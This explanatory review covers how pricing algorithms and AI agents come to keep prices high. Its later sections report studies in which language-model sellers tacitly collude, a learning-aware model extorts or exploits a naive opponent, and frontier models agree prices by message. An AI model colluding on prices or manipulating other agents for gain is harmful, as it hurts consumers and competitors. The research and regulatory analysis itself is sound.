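The theorem also excludes one exceptional value of the ratio, about 2.13. In the example, q is 0.5 and the ratio is 5, which is above the bound of 3.67. The bound rises steeply as complements weaken, and at a q of 0.9 the ratio would have to be nearly 28.

The two sellers from the introduction fail this test. If they could charge only 4 or 6, the payoffs R, T, S and P would be 36, 40, 24 and 32. Their prices are complements and q is again 0.5, but the ratio is only 1. Under the equations, when the starting probability is 0.9, each seller has a reason to learn faster than an equally fast rival at every speed, so there is no equilibrium with equal speeds. A regulator who knows only that prices are complements therefore couldn't conclude that pricing algorithms will learn slowly.

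The equilibrium also depends on where the algorithms start. The theorem guarantees one only when both start at the same probability, close to a critical value, and it doesn't specify how close. In the example the critical value is about 0.82, and 0.9 may not be close enough, so the equilibrium from that start rests on a numerical calculation. With the same payoffs and a start of 0.5, each firm would again want to learn faster than an equally fast rival, because slow learning is profitable only if prices have a long way to fall.

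Where the slow equilibrium exists, the learning speed that owners choose is proportional to their discount rate, so halving the rate halves the speed. At an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year (a δ of about 0.95), the firms in the example would choose algorithms that take about 50 years to reach the competitive price.

### Slowness and myopia as commitments

Owners are unlikely to leave a setting alone for 50 years, and in this model they would soon want to change it. In the example, the algorithms fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in about half the time the whole descent takes. An owner that could choose again at that point would make its algorithm learn faster, for the reason just given. Choosing a slow algorithm therefore has to work as a commitment, meaning a choice the firm can't easily reverse.

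Economists have long studied how firms gain from such commitments. The classic treatment, Fudenberg and Tirole's *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984), classifies commitments by whether they make a firm tougher or softer towards its rivals, and whether the rivals then become tougher or softer themselves. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page on the economist Eric Rasmusen's website, gives the example of a company that enters Sony's market with a small capacity so that Sony won't feel threatened.

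A fast algorithm is a tough commitment because it lowers the firm's price quickly. Under strategic substitutes, toughness makes the rival softer, so the owner should choose the fastest algorithm it can, which Fudenberg and Tirole call the "top dog" strategy. Under strategic complements, toughness makes the rival tougher, so a firm may do better by holding back, as a "puppy dog". Their framework assumes that rivals see the commitment before they act. In the pricing model, the owners choose at the same time and needn't see each other's speeds, because the rival's algorithm responds to prices.

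In the pricing model, owners choose only how fast their algorithms learn. The algorithms are assumed to be short-sighted, so the model doesn't show whether a patient firm would choose to be short-sighted. *Could myopic pricing be a strategic choice in marketing channels?* (Benchekroun, Martin-Herran and Taboubi, 2009) addresses that question for manufacturers that sell through a retailer. Customers in its model compare today's price with a reference price formed from past prices. A myopic firm ignores how retail prices change over time and so neglects their effect on the reference price.

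*Price Coordination in Distribution Channels* (Martín-Herrán and Taboubi, 2014) illustrates reference prices with Apple's music store. Apple had long sold songs for 99 cents, and when it raised the price to $1.29, sales fell more than it had expected. A far-sighted seller would have considered that a low price now makes a later price look expensive.

Benchekroun and colleagues find that with one manufacturer and one retailer, myopia raises their combined profit if the reference price has a small enough effect on demand. The same holds for competing manufacturers if their products are different enough. A likely reason is that the manufacturer and the retailer each add a markup, which pushes the retail price above the level that would maximise their combined profit. A far-sighted firm also keeps its price high to protect the reference price. A myopic firm does not, so it charges less and the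 retail price moves closer to the profit-maximising level. If the reference price strongly affects demand, the myopic firm may charge too little.

Higher combined profit doesn't show that either firm would choose myopia out of self-interest, because the other firm might receive all of the gain. In a related model from *Dual role of price and myopia in a marketing channel* (2006), however, the retail price also affects how the brand's potential market grows, and the retailer's myopia raises both firms' payoffs.

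In both channel models, the firms supply each other, and a firm ignores its effect on future customers. Strategic myopia towards a competitor is different, but it can be profitable for a similar reason. In each case, a firm that considered the future and acted on it directly would provoke or produce prices that leave it worse off.

### Owners who choose the discount factor

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), simulated owners choose how short-sighted their pricing algorithms are. Two owners each set a Q-learning algorithm's discount factor δ, its learning rate and how often it tries a random price. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each price will eventually earn. The two algorithms then compete for 40,000 rounds with seven possible prices, and the cheaper seller in each round gets all the customers.

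The researchers simulated all one million pairs of settings, 40 times each. When the owners weighted every round's profit equally, there was only one equilibrium, in which both chose a δ of 0.22, a learning rate of 0.12 and random prices 28% of the time. Prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. Owners who weighted all rounds equally therefore chose algorithms that give a payoff three rounds away about 1% of the weight of the same payoff today.

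This is direct evidence that patient owners can do best with short-sighted algorithms, but the reason may have little to do with influencing the rival. When a second version of the simulation scored the algorithms only on what they had learned by the end, the equilibrium δ rose to 0.99, so the low δ seems to depend on what the algorithms lose while learning. A short-sighted algorithm may find decent prices sooner, and the simulations don't separate this advantage from any effect on the rival.

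The two owners' combined profit was highest when their algorithms had different settings. One algorithm learned fast, experimented often and had a high δ, while the other learned slowly, experimented little and was short-sighted, and the short-sighted one earned more. Neither owner's settings were a best reply to the other's, so Carissimo and colleagues argue that high prices between these algorithms require the owners to coordinate their settings.

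### Relaxing the assumptions

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) is less reassuring about coordination than the earlier simulation. Its firms each chose an algorithm that had already been trained and a rule for how it adapts to a new rival. When the firms had equal costs, each of the three kinds of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level, without the firms needing to agree on settings. The results may differ because training cost these firms nothing, whereas owners in the earlier simulation lost profit whenever their algorithms tried a bad price.

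Unequal costs made high prices much harder to sustain among the Q-learning algorithms. This matters for the learning-speed model too, because its theorem covers only firms with identical payoffs and starting points. The theorem also covers only two firms. With many sellers, one slow algorithm would probably have less influence on how fast the others cut their prices, so each owner would have less reason to choose a slow one.

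The restriction to two prices may matter even more. With only two prices, the gain from undercutting stays large until an algorithm reaches the low price and stops. When firms can choose from a continuous range, as the sellers in the introduction could, the gain from a further small cut shrinks to zero as prices approach the competitive level. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that firms always prefer faster learning near a stable equilibrium. Firms should therefore find slow learning most attractive in markets where prices start far above the competitive level.

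To calculate the right speed, the owners also have to know all four payoffs and the starting point. The algorithms have to know exactly how much they would gain by cutting the price, which a real algorithm would have to estimate from sales that also vary for other reasons. Since slowing from 1 to 0.91 gained firm 1 less than 0.1%, an owner testing different speeds in a noisy market would have trouble noticing the benefit. The owner could still notice the much larger loss from an algorithm that dropped to the low price at once.

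Unlike the other assumptions, the assumption that prices eventually become competitive makes the result more worrying. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues deliberately chose algorithms that can't sustain high prices, yet the algorithms' owners still profit from a long transition to competitive prices. The researchers conclude that regulators can't rely on an algorithm's long-run behaviour and may need to examine how firms chose its settings.

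Many pricing tools don't have this limitation, because they follow rules that respond to what the rival did. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked 966 people to build such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Pairs of participants chose a starting price from 2 to 10 and decided how their algorithm should react after winning or losing the sale. They then couldn't change it for 50 periods. The competitive price was 2, but any price up to 10 could be an equilibrium, because the rules could punish undercutting and nobody could change them near the end.

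Average prices were above 2 even when participants received no advice. They were highest when the dashboard had a button for starting at 10 and then matching the other seller's price, with an explanation that both sellers would profit if they both did this. After about the first ten periods of each 50-period game, prices were mostly stable, declining slightly at most. These owners kept prices up mainly by starting high and choosing lenient rules, and their algorithms had no built-in tendency to lower prices towards the competitive level.

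Language models also designed algorithms for the same market. Models that reasoned before answering often chose to match the rival's price, and they achieved higher prices than the human participants. Models that answered without reasoning chose to undercut more often, and their prices were low. In all of these cases, the foresight comes from whoever designs the algorithm. A learning algorithm that took account of its rival's learning could have some of that foresight itself.

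## Learning agents that do or do not anticipate each other's learning

A pricing algorithm that could predict how its rival's algorithm learns might steer that learning without relying on its owner to choose the right speed. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of foresight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other, even if both have a high δ.

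### Why patient naive learners defect

The agents in these experiments learn strategies, which are rules for responding to earlier moves. A simple strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A naive learner can discover that its partner reciprocates cooperation, and it will value this if δ is high. But it does not account for how the partner's strategy will change as the partner learns.

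Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Let s be the partner's responsiveness, which is how much more likely it is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. Cooperating loses the agent 1 now and gains it an expected 2s in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if 2δs is greater than 1, where δ is the agent's discount factor. At a δ of 0.96, s must be above 0.52, and even for a perfectly patient agent it must be above 0.5. If the partner's two probabilities of cooperating are random numbers between 0 and 1, s exceeds 0.52 only about one time in nine, and against most such partners the agent earns more by defecting, however patient it is.

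Naive learners also have little reason to become responsive. Returning a partner's cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each time, and a naive learner doesn't expect its partner to learn from this, because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed. As both agents become less responsive, defection becomes the best reply for each. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

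### Anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA that takes the partner's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategies, written as lists of numbers, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs. If agent 1 is a naive learner, it repeatedly takes the step

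θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁.

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change in θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead takes the step

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂],

where η is the step size that it assumes for agent 2. In the added term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a small change in agent 1's strategy would alter agent 2's next naive step, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much a change in agent 2's strategy is worth to agent 1. Their product is what agent 1 gains by steering agent 2's next update.

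For example, suppose that δ is 0.96 and agent 2 cooperates half the time whatever happens. Each unit of agent 1's responsiveness, s, would lower its payoff by 0.48 a round because it would return cooperation more often, so the naive step never raises s. But each unit of s also makes cooperating more rewarding for agent 2 by 1.92, and each unit of extra cooperation by agent 2 adds 2 to agent 1's payoff. With η at 0.5, LOLA's added term is 0.5 × 2 × 1.92, or 1.92. This exceeds the loss of 0.48, so agent 1 becomes more responsive. When s passes 0.52, agent 2 starts to earn more by cooperating.

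In the original experiment, pairs of agents with five-number strategies and a δ of 0.96 went through 50 training runs. Two LOLA agents learned strategies matching tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, in 81% of runs. Two naive learners did so in 21% of runs, and they earned almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner. The table gives average payoffs per round, raised by 2 so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1.

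| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA, which anticipates its partner's learning, gained an agent 0.71 against a naive partner and 0.50 against a LOLA partner. The naive partner also earned far more against LOLA than against another naive learner. A second-order LOLA agent, which assumes its partner uses LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did.

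LOLA also worked in a game where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. These LOLA agents could read their partner's exact parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to reveal. When they had to estimate the parameters from their partner's moves, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%.

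Each LOLA agent models its partner as naive, even when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" for this reason, since they expect to shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) explains that another successor, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with a steadier learning rule. Basic LOLA is also short-sighted, because it considers only one of the partner's future updates.

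### Teaching a short-sighted opponent

Economists had a theory of how a player can steer another's learning before most of these algorithms existed. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Burkhard Schipper considers learners that know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves, but don't know the other players' payoffs. Researchers have found learning rules of this kind that, if all players use them, lead to equilibrium in every game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes). Schipper proves that a player whose opponent uses such a rule has an incentive not to use one.

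His example has two players, Rowena and Colin. The payoffs come, with some rounding, from a market in which two sellers choose quantities. Rowena's payoff is first in each cell.

| | Colin brings 2.7 | Colin brings 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena brings 3.6 | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena brings 5.4 | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In any single round, Rowena earns more by bringing 3.6, whatever Colin does. Colin's best reply to 3.6 is also 3.6, so in equilibrium they earn 13 each. But if Rowena brings 5.4 every time, Colin learns to bring 2.7, which earns him 7 instead of 6, and Rowena earns 15. The quantities are strategic substitutes, so Rowena can get Colin to reduce his quantity by raising hers.

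Colin can't avoid this by using a better learning rule of the same kind. In another game with the same payoffs for Colin, bringing 5.4 earns Rowena 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9. There 5.4 really is Rowena's best action, and a rule that finds the equilibrium has to settle on 2.7 for Colin. Since Colin sees only Rowena's moves and his own payoffs, he can't tell the two games apart if Rowena behaves the same way in both.

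Rowena does need some patience, because she earns 9 instead of 13 while Colin is still bringing 3.6, and only afterwards gains 2 a round. If Colin adjusts after one round, teaching him is worthwhile when her δ is above two-thirds. Her δ has to be above 0.92 if he takes five rounds and above 0.96 if he takes ten. Schipper's comparison doesn't require this patience because it uses long-run average payoffs, which a temporary loss doesn't affect.

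Schipper also shows that the example generalizes. Averaged over all two-player games that have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, a teacher can secure at least the payoff of a player who moves first and commits to an action, which is more than the equilibrium payoff. An opponent that only follows its own learning rule therefore makes foresight more valuable, as in the LOLA experiment. Some people exploit such opponents. In one laboratory experiment that Schipper describes, people chose quantities against a computer that always made its best one-period reply. One participant found a repeating cycle of four quantities that earned more than committing to the best single quantity.

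In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can't teach its partner to cooperate by committing to one action. If it always cooperates, the partner only learns that defecting is safe. It has to follow a conditional rule such as tit-for-tat, and the partner has to be able to learn what the rule rewards.

### A far-sighted learner against a naive one

A conditional rule can also reward the partner just enough to keep it cooperating. Suppose, with the same payoffs as before, that a far-sighted agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A naive learner with a δ of 0.96 does best by always cooperating, since the far-sighted agent's responsiveness of 0.6 exceeds the 0.52 needed. The naive learner then earns 0.2 a round while the far-sighted agent earns 1.4. Researchers call this extortion. The naive learner still earns more than it would under mutual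 defection, but it does most of the cooperating.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents that discovered extortion for themselves. A naive agent sees only the game it is playing and updates its strategy after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of games and updates only at the end, so its training rewards anything that improves the partner's later behaviour. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need access to its partner's parameters or learning rule. Against naive learners, it learned to extort them even when it initially always defected. In a version with neural networks, it defected little at the start of each series and exploited the partner's cooperation towards the end.

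Language models can do this to each other too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on 20-round games. The naive copy updated after every game. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games and saw a running count of all the outcomes. In their prisoner's dilemma, each copy scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 4 and the cooperator scored 0.

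| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's opponent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma fared much worse than LOLA's naive partner. It kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected, although it could have earned at least 1 a round by defecting too. Extortion in the earlier sense can't explain this, because it leaves the partner with some reward for cooperating. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then the opponent probably defected so rarely that it had little chance to learn how much more it could earn by defecting. A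 patient opponent that learned in the same way could also have kept cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of all the outcomes in the current game, but both still ended up at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone gave it no advantage. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, cooperating for longer with the less cooperative ones before exploiting them.

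The same method helped both players when the shaper had nothing to gain from exploitation. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing. Going for a hare is safer, and 90% of the runs with two naive learners ended with both doing so. With a shaper, both players consistently ended up going for the stag. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and it led its opponent to cooperate almost all the time. So a far-sighted agent's influence on a naive one can produce either exploitation or cooperation, depending on which gives the far-sighted agent a higher payoff. The evidence comes from one small model that could answer only with a single letter, and longer messages might make an opponent easier to persuade or quicker to notice the shaper's influence.

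### Two far-sighted learners

Two agents that both practise extortion do badly at first. If each cooperates 60% of the time after the other's cooperation and never after a defection, cooperation soon dies out. But each responds to cooperation strongly enough that the other gains by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion against naive partners and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative.

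But they needed that earlier experience. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. Learning-aware agents update only after a long series of games, so they never see each other learn during the series and have no evidence that their own moves can influence learning. Naive partners supply that evidence, which gives learning-aware agents a reason to look further ahead instead of making them more short-sighted. Meulemans and colleagues therefore call short-sighted agents "essential" for full cooperation among the far-sighted ones.

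The analysis also explains why LOLA worked despite wrongly assuming that its partner is a naive learner. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined partner still resembles the real one. If it looks many updates ahead, the imagined partner becomes a naive learner that is easy to extort. Two such agents both attempt extortion and earn little. Looking further ahead therefore made the outcome worse, because each agent was wrong about how the other learned. Results improved when a term was added for playing against the partner's current strategy.

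Later work by an overlapping team at Google, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), suggests that naive learners aren't strictly necessary. The team trained small neural networks on games of 100 rounds. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. It didn't know which kind of partner it had, so it had to work out the strategy from that partner's moves and adapt before the game ended. This is in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to what it has just seen, without changing its parameters.

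The networks came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods, but they ended in mutual defection in two comparison experiments. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the partners that played fixed strategies. In the other, they told each network at the start what kind of partner it faced and, if the partner played a fixed strategy, what that strategy's probabilities were. Networks with that information no longer had to learn during the game, so their partners had no reason to teach them.

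Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process step by step. A network trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each one during a game. They froze that network and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion. Two networks trained in this way moved towards cooperation when they played each other, but with the simpler of the two training methods, some pairs later returned to defection. Each network is effectively a naive learner within a game and a far-sighted one across many games, because its slower parameter updates can exploit how its partners adapt.

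Large language models also adapt to what they have just seen, and developers train them on varied text and tasks. Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with diverse partners could therefore lead them to cooperate as well. This is still a conjecture, because their experiments used only the prisoner's dilemma and networks far smaller than a language model. Some of the partners would also have to respond to the model's behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that training language models against each other in the ordinary way consistently made them greedy, across several families of models. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, another method that accounts for the partner's response. Their models learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and resisted exploitation even by agents trained to exploit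 them.

### Planning further ahead with a fixed model of the partner

An agent can also plan several rounds ahead without expecting its partner to learn anything new. It only needs to predict how the partner will respond to each move. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests how planning depth affects such agents in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. The agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that mainly means maximising a weighted average of the agent's own payoff and its partner's. The weight on the partner's payoff, λ, ranges from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for an agent that cares only about its partner.

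One agent planned one, two or three rounds ahead. Its partner had the same λ and always planned one round ahead. The table shows how often both cooperated, averaged over 20 runs of 100 rounds.

| Weight on partner's payoff (λ) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

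Deeper planning slightly reduced cooperation where the agents were undecided and made almost no difference elsewhere. A partner's next move in these pairs barely depended on what the agent had just done, so cooperating now did very little to make the partner cooperate later.

Against tit-for-tat, by contrast, planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation. With λ at 0.3, an agent that planned one round ahead cooperated 47% of the time, and one that planned two rounds ahead did so 95% of the time. A purely selfish agent would have a similar reason to cooperate when planning further ahead. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, a one-round planner would earn 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects. A two-round planner would earn 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice, but 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating now and defecting next time, so it cooperates now. In the next round it plans again and puts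 off defecting for the same reason.

Albarracin and colleagues conclude that planning further ahead amplifies whatever the agent already expects of its partner. In a simpler version of the model, with λ at 0.3, looking four rounds ahead instead of one lowered cooperation from 78% to 56% under the standard payoffs, but raised it from 17% to 20% when the temptation to defect was weaker. If an agent expects its partner to ignore its moves, planning further ahead won't change what it does, even if the partner would have reciprocated.

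Albarracin and colleagues also gave selfish agents a detailed, continually updated model of their partner, and two such agents still almost never cooperated. They take this as evidence that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also cares about the partner's payoff. But these agents planned only one round ahead, so defecting was their best move whatever they expected of their partner. LOLA agents are just as selfish, but they learned to cooperate because they accounted for how their partners would respond later.

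## A patient language-model seller against a short-sighted one

A language model can run a shop without training in that market, and its owner can set its horizon with a line in the prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to pair a patient seller with a short-sighted one. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a patient agent comes to act like a short-sighted rival. The sellers could influence each other only through their prices, whereas frontier models running simulated vending businesses have agreed on prices by message.

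### The patience threshold

Suppose two identical sellers both charge a high price, and each will switch to the competitive price for good if the other ever undercuts it. Let C be a seller's profit per period while both keep the price high, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit when both charge the competitive price. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, keeping the price high is worth C/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

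δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the loss in each later period. For the two sellers in the introduction, the formula gives 4.5/8.5, the 0.53 reported there.

The high price lasts only if both sellers meet the threshold, because either one can end it by undercutting. A seller with a δ of zero will undercut no matter how patient its rival is, just as it would defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

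In Keppo and colleagues' market, each unit costs $1 to make, and seller 1's share of the potential customers is

e<sup>8 − 4p₁</sup> / (e<sup>8 − 4p₁</sup> + e<sup>8 − 4p₂</sup> + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents people who buy from neither seller. The competitive price is $1.47, at which each seller earns $22.30 per 100 potential customers. The monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is $1.92 and earns each of them $33.75.

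If both sellers charge $1.80, each earns $32.66, and either could earn $36.36 for one period by cutting its price to $1.61. The threshold is therefore about 0.26. It falls to about 0.17 if both charge $1.69 and rises to 0.39 if both charge the monopoly price.

Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula, but in their model a seller that undercuts can only drop all the way to the competitive price. This earns less than the best reply, so the model understates the gain from undercutting. At $1.80 it would give a threshold of 0.11, which is lower than the patience the sellers need. The experiment avoids the problem by using discount factors of 0.95 and 0, well away from either threshold.

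### Prices in matched and mixed pairs

The sellers in the main experiment were copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that anyone can download. In each round, the prompt gave the model its unit cost, its discount factor and the pricing strategy it had written in the previous round. The prompt also listed the seller's own prices, sales and profits and the rival's prices for up to 100 past rounds, but not the demand formula. The model replied with a price, its reasons and a strategy for future rounds. In a trial as the only seller, it found a price within 1% of the most profitable one by round 224.

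Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times. A run stopped once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. They later repeated the main pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each one five times.

| Pair | DeepSeek: average price | Compared with competitive price | GPT-5-mini: average price | Compared with competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
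| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | +22% | $2.31 | +57% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | $1.47 | about 0% | $1.05 | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% | $2.00 | +36% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | +7% | $2.09 | +42% |

The matched DeepSeek pairs behaved as the theory predicts. The patient sellers kept prices high, often saying they wanted to avoid a price war, and the short-sighted ones settled at the competitive price.

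The theory predicts the competitive price for the mixed pair too, since one of the two sellers does not meet the threshold. But the mixed pair still raised its price, by a little under half as much as the patient pair did.

### How far the patient seller moved

In one mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged $1.653 on average once prices had settled, and the short-sighted one charged $1.602. Under the demand formula, the patient seller's best one-period reply was about $1.53 and the short-sighted seller's was about $1.55, so both charged more than a seller that cared only about the current round would have. The patient seller's price was about halfway between its best one-period reply and the $1.80 that patient pairs charged.

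The short-sighted seller earned about $29.80 per 100 potential customers and the patient one about $26.40. Both earned more than they would have at the competitive price. The patient seller could have earned about 6% more in any one round by cutting its price to $1.53.

It may have had a good reason to do so. Suppose the short-sighted seller always predicts the patient seller's price correctly and sets its own price to maximise its profit for that period. Prices are strategic complements, so when the patient seller charges more, the short-sighted seller does too. The patient seller's most profitable steady price in this market is about $1.64, and the short-sighted seller's best reply is about $1.55. At these prices the patient seller earns $23.70 per 100 potential customers, compared with $22.30 if both charge the competitive price. It must be patient enough to resist undercutting the other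 seller, which requires a δ of at least about 0.54 if a cut would return both sellers to the competitive price for good.

The patient seller's actual price of $1.653 was very close to $1.64, the price a far-sighted seller should charge a short-sighted one. Its pricing well below $1.80 is therefore not evidence that it had become short-sighted. One run can't show that the model worked this out, and its stated reasoning was simpler. It wrote that $1.65 would avoid a price war with an opponent charging around $1.60.

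The short-sighted seller's price is harder to interpret. It charged five cents more than its best reply, but this reduced its profit by less than 1%, a loss that a model estimating demand could easily miss. Its stated plan was to price slightly below its rival if the rival raised its price. A seller that follows this rule will raise its price when a patient rival does, sometimes above the level that maximizes its immediate profit.

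The stopping rule also affects what the experiment could find. It ends a run when the two prices are similar, even if both are still rising or falling. The prices just calculated, $1.64 and $1.55, are about 6% apart, so they would never satisfy the rule. The run that Keppo and colleagues describe ended after 103 rounds, almost as early as the rule allowed. If it had continued, the patient seller might have lowered its price further or raised it again.

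The patient model's parameters and the δ in its prompt stayed the same throughout a run. However, the model carried its written strategy from one round to the next, which could preserve a habit of charging less. Giving it a patient partner halfway through a run would have tested this. Keppo and colleagues did not do so, and they say their experiments don't identify how the models arrive at their prices.

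### GPT-5-mini and the meaning of a zero discount factor

Keppo and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini shows the same overall pattern, because mixed pairs again charged less than patient pairs. Two patient sellers charged well above the monopoly price and lost so many customers that, according to the demand formula, each earned about $23.90 per 100, hardly more than at the competitive price. By the same formula, each member of the mixed pair earned about $33.30, close to the maximum, if both charged about $2.00. A short-sighted partner therefore seems to have helped the patient seller by bringing the price down.

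The short-sighted pairs made a different mistake, pricing too low even for immediate profit. At $1.05, five cents above cost, each seller earned about $2.30 per 100 potential customers. Either could have more than tripled that in the same round by raising its own price to about $1.33. A seller that cares only about today has reason to raise its price, so impatience can't explain prices 29% below the competitive level.

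In another set of runs, the prompt told the sellers to avoid tacit collusion, which means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. Patient pairs given this instruction charged $1.04. This suggests that GPT-5-mini may have treated both a zero discount factor and a warning against collusion as instructions to compete as hard as possible.

But the short-sighted seller did not compete that hard against a patient one. If its rival charged $2.00, it could have earned about 30% more in that round by charging $1.69 than by matching the price. Yet the mixed pair's average price was about $2.00, three-quarters of the way from the short-sighted pair's price to the patient pair's. With DeepSeek, the two kinds of seller moved their prices towards each other by similar amounts. With GPT-5-mini, most of the change came from the short-sighted seller, which is the opposite of far-sighted agents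 copying short-sighted ones.

### Setting patience with words

A model may not act on a number in its prompt as an economist would expect. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) show how much the wording of a prompt matters. They put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in a market with the same demand and costs for 300 rounds. Every prompt told the sellers to maximise long-run profit. One version, the profit prompt, also told them not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, suggested trying aggressive prices and said that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

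In 21 runs with each prompt, sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and prices were much higher with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues then gave one seller the profit prompt and its rival the other prompt. The seller with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself but still more than its rival, and it earned less than the rival. Keppo and colleagues' mixed run showed the same pattern, although Fish and colleagues' sellers both had a long-run goal. A difference in emphasis can therefore produce much the same result as a difference in stated patience.

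The models' written concerns about price wars were at least part of the cause of the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market from there. The seller then charged substantially more than it had in the original run.

They also tested impatience by adding a statement to the undercutting prompt that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices averaged $1.685 in 12 runs, almost the same as the $1.689 without it. The sellers' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars with the statement, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to the future.

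Fish and colleagues treat this as evidence that prices stay high even when sellers are told to discount the future. But the sentence gives no figure for how much less later profit is worth. Even a seller with a δ of 0.2 would be patient enough to keep the price at $1.69, so a rational seller could follow the instruction without changing its price. Keppo and colleagues explicitly set δ to zero, which a rational seller could not follow while keeping its price high, and prices did fall.

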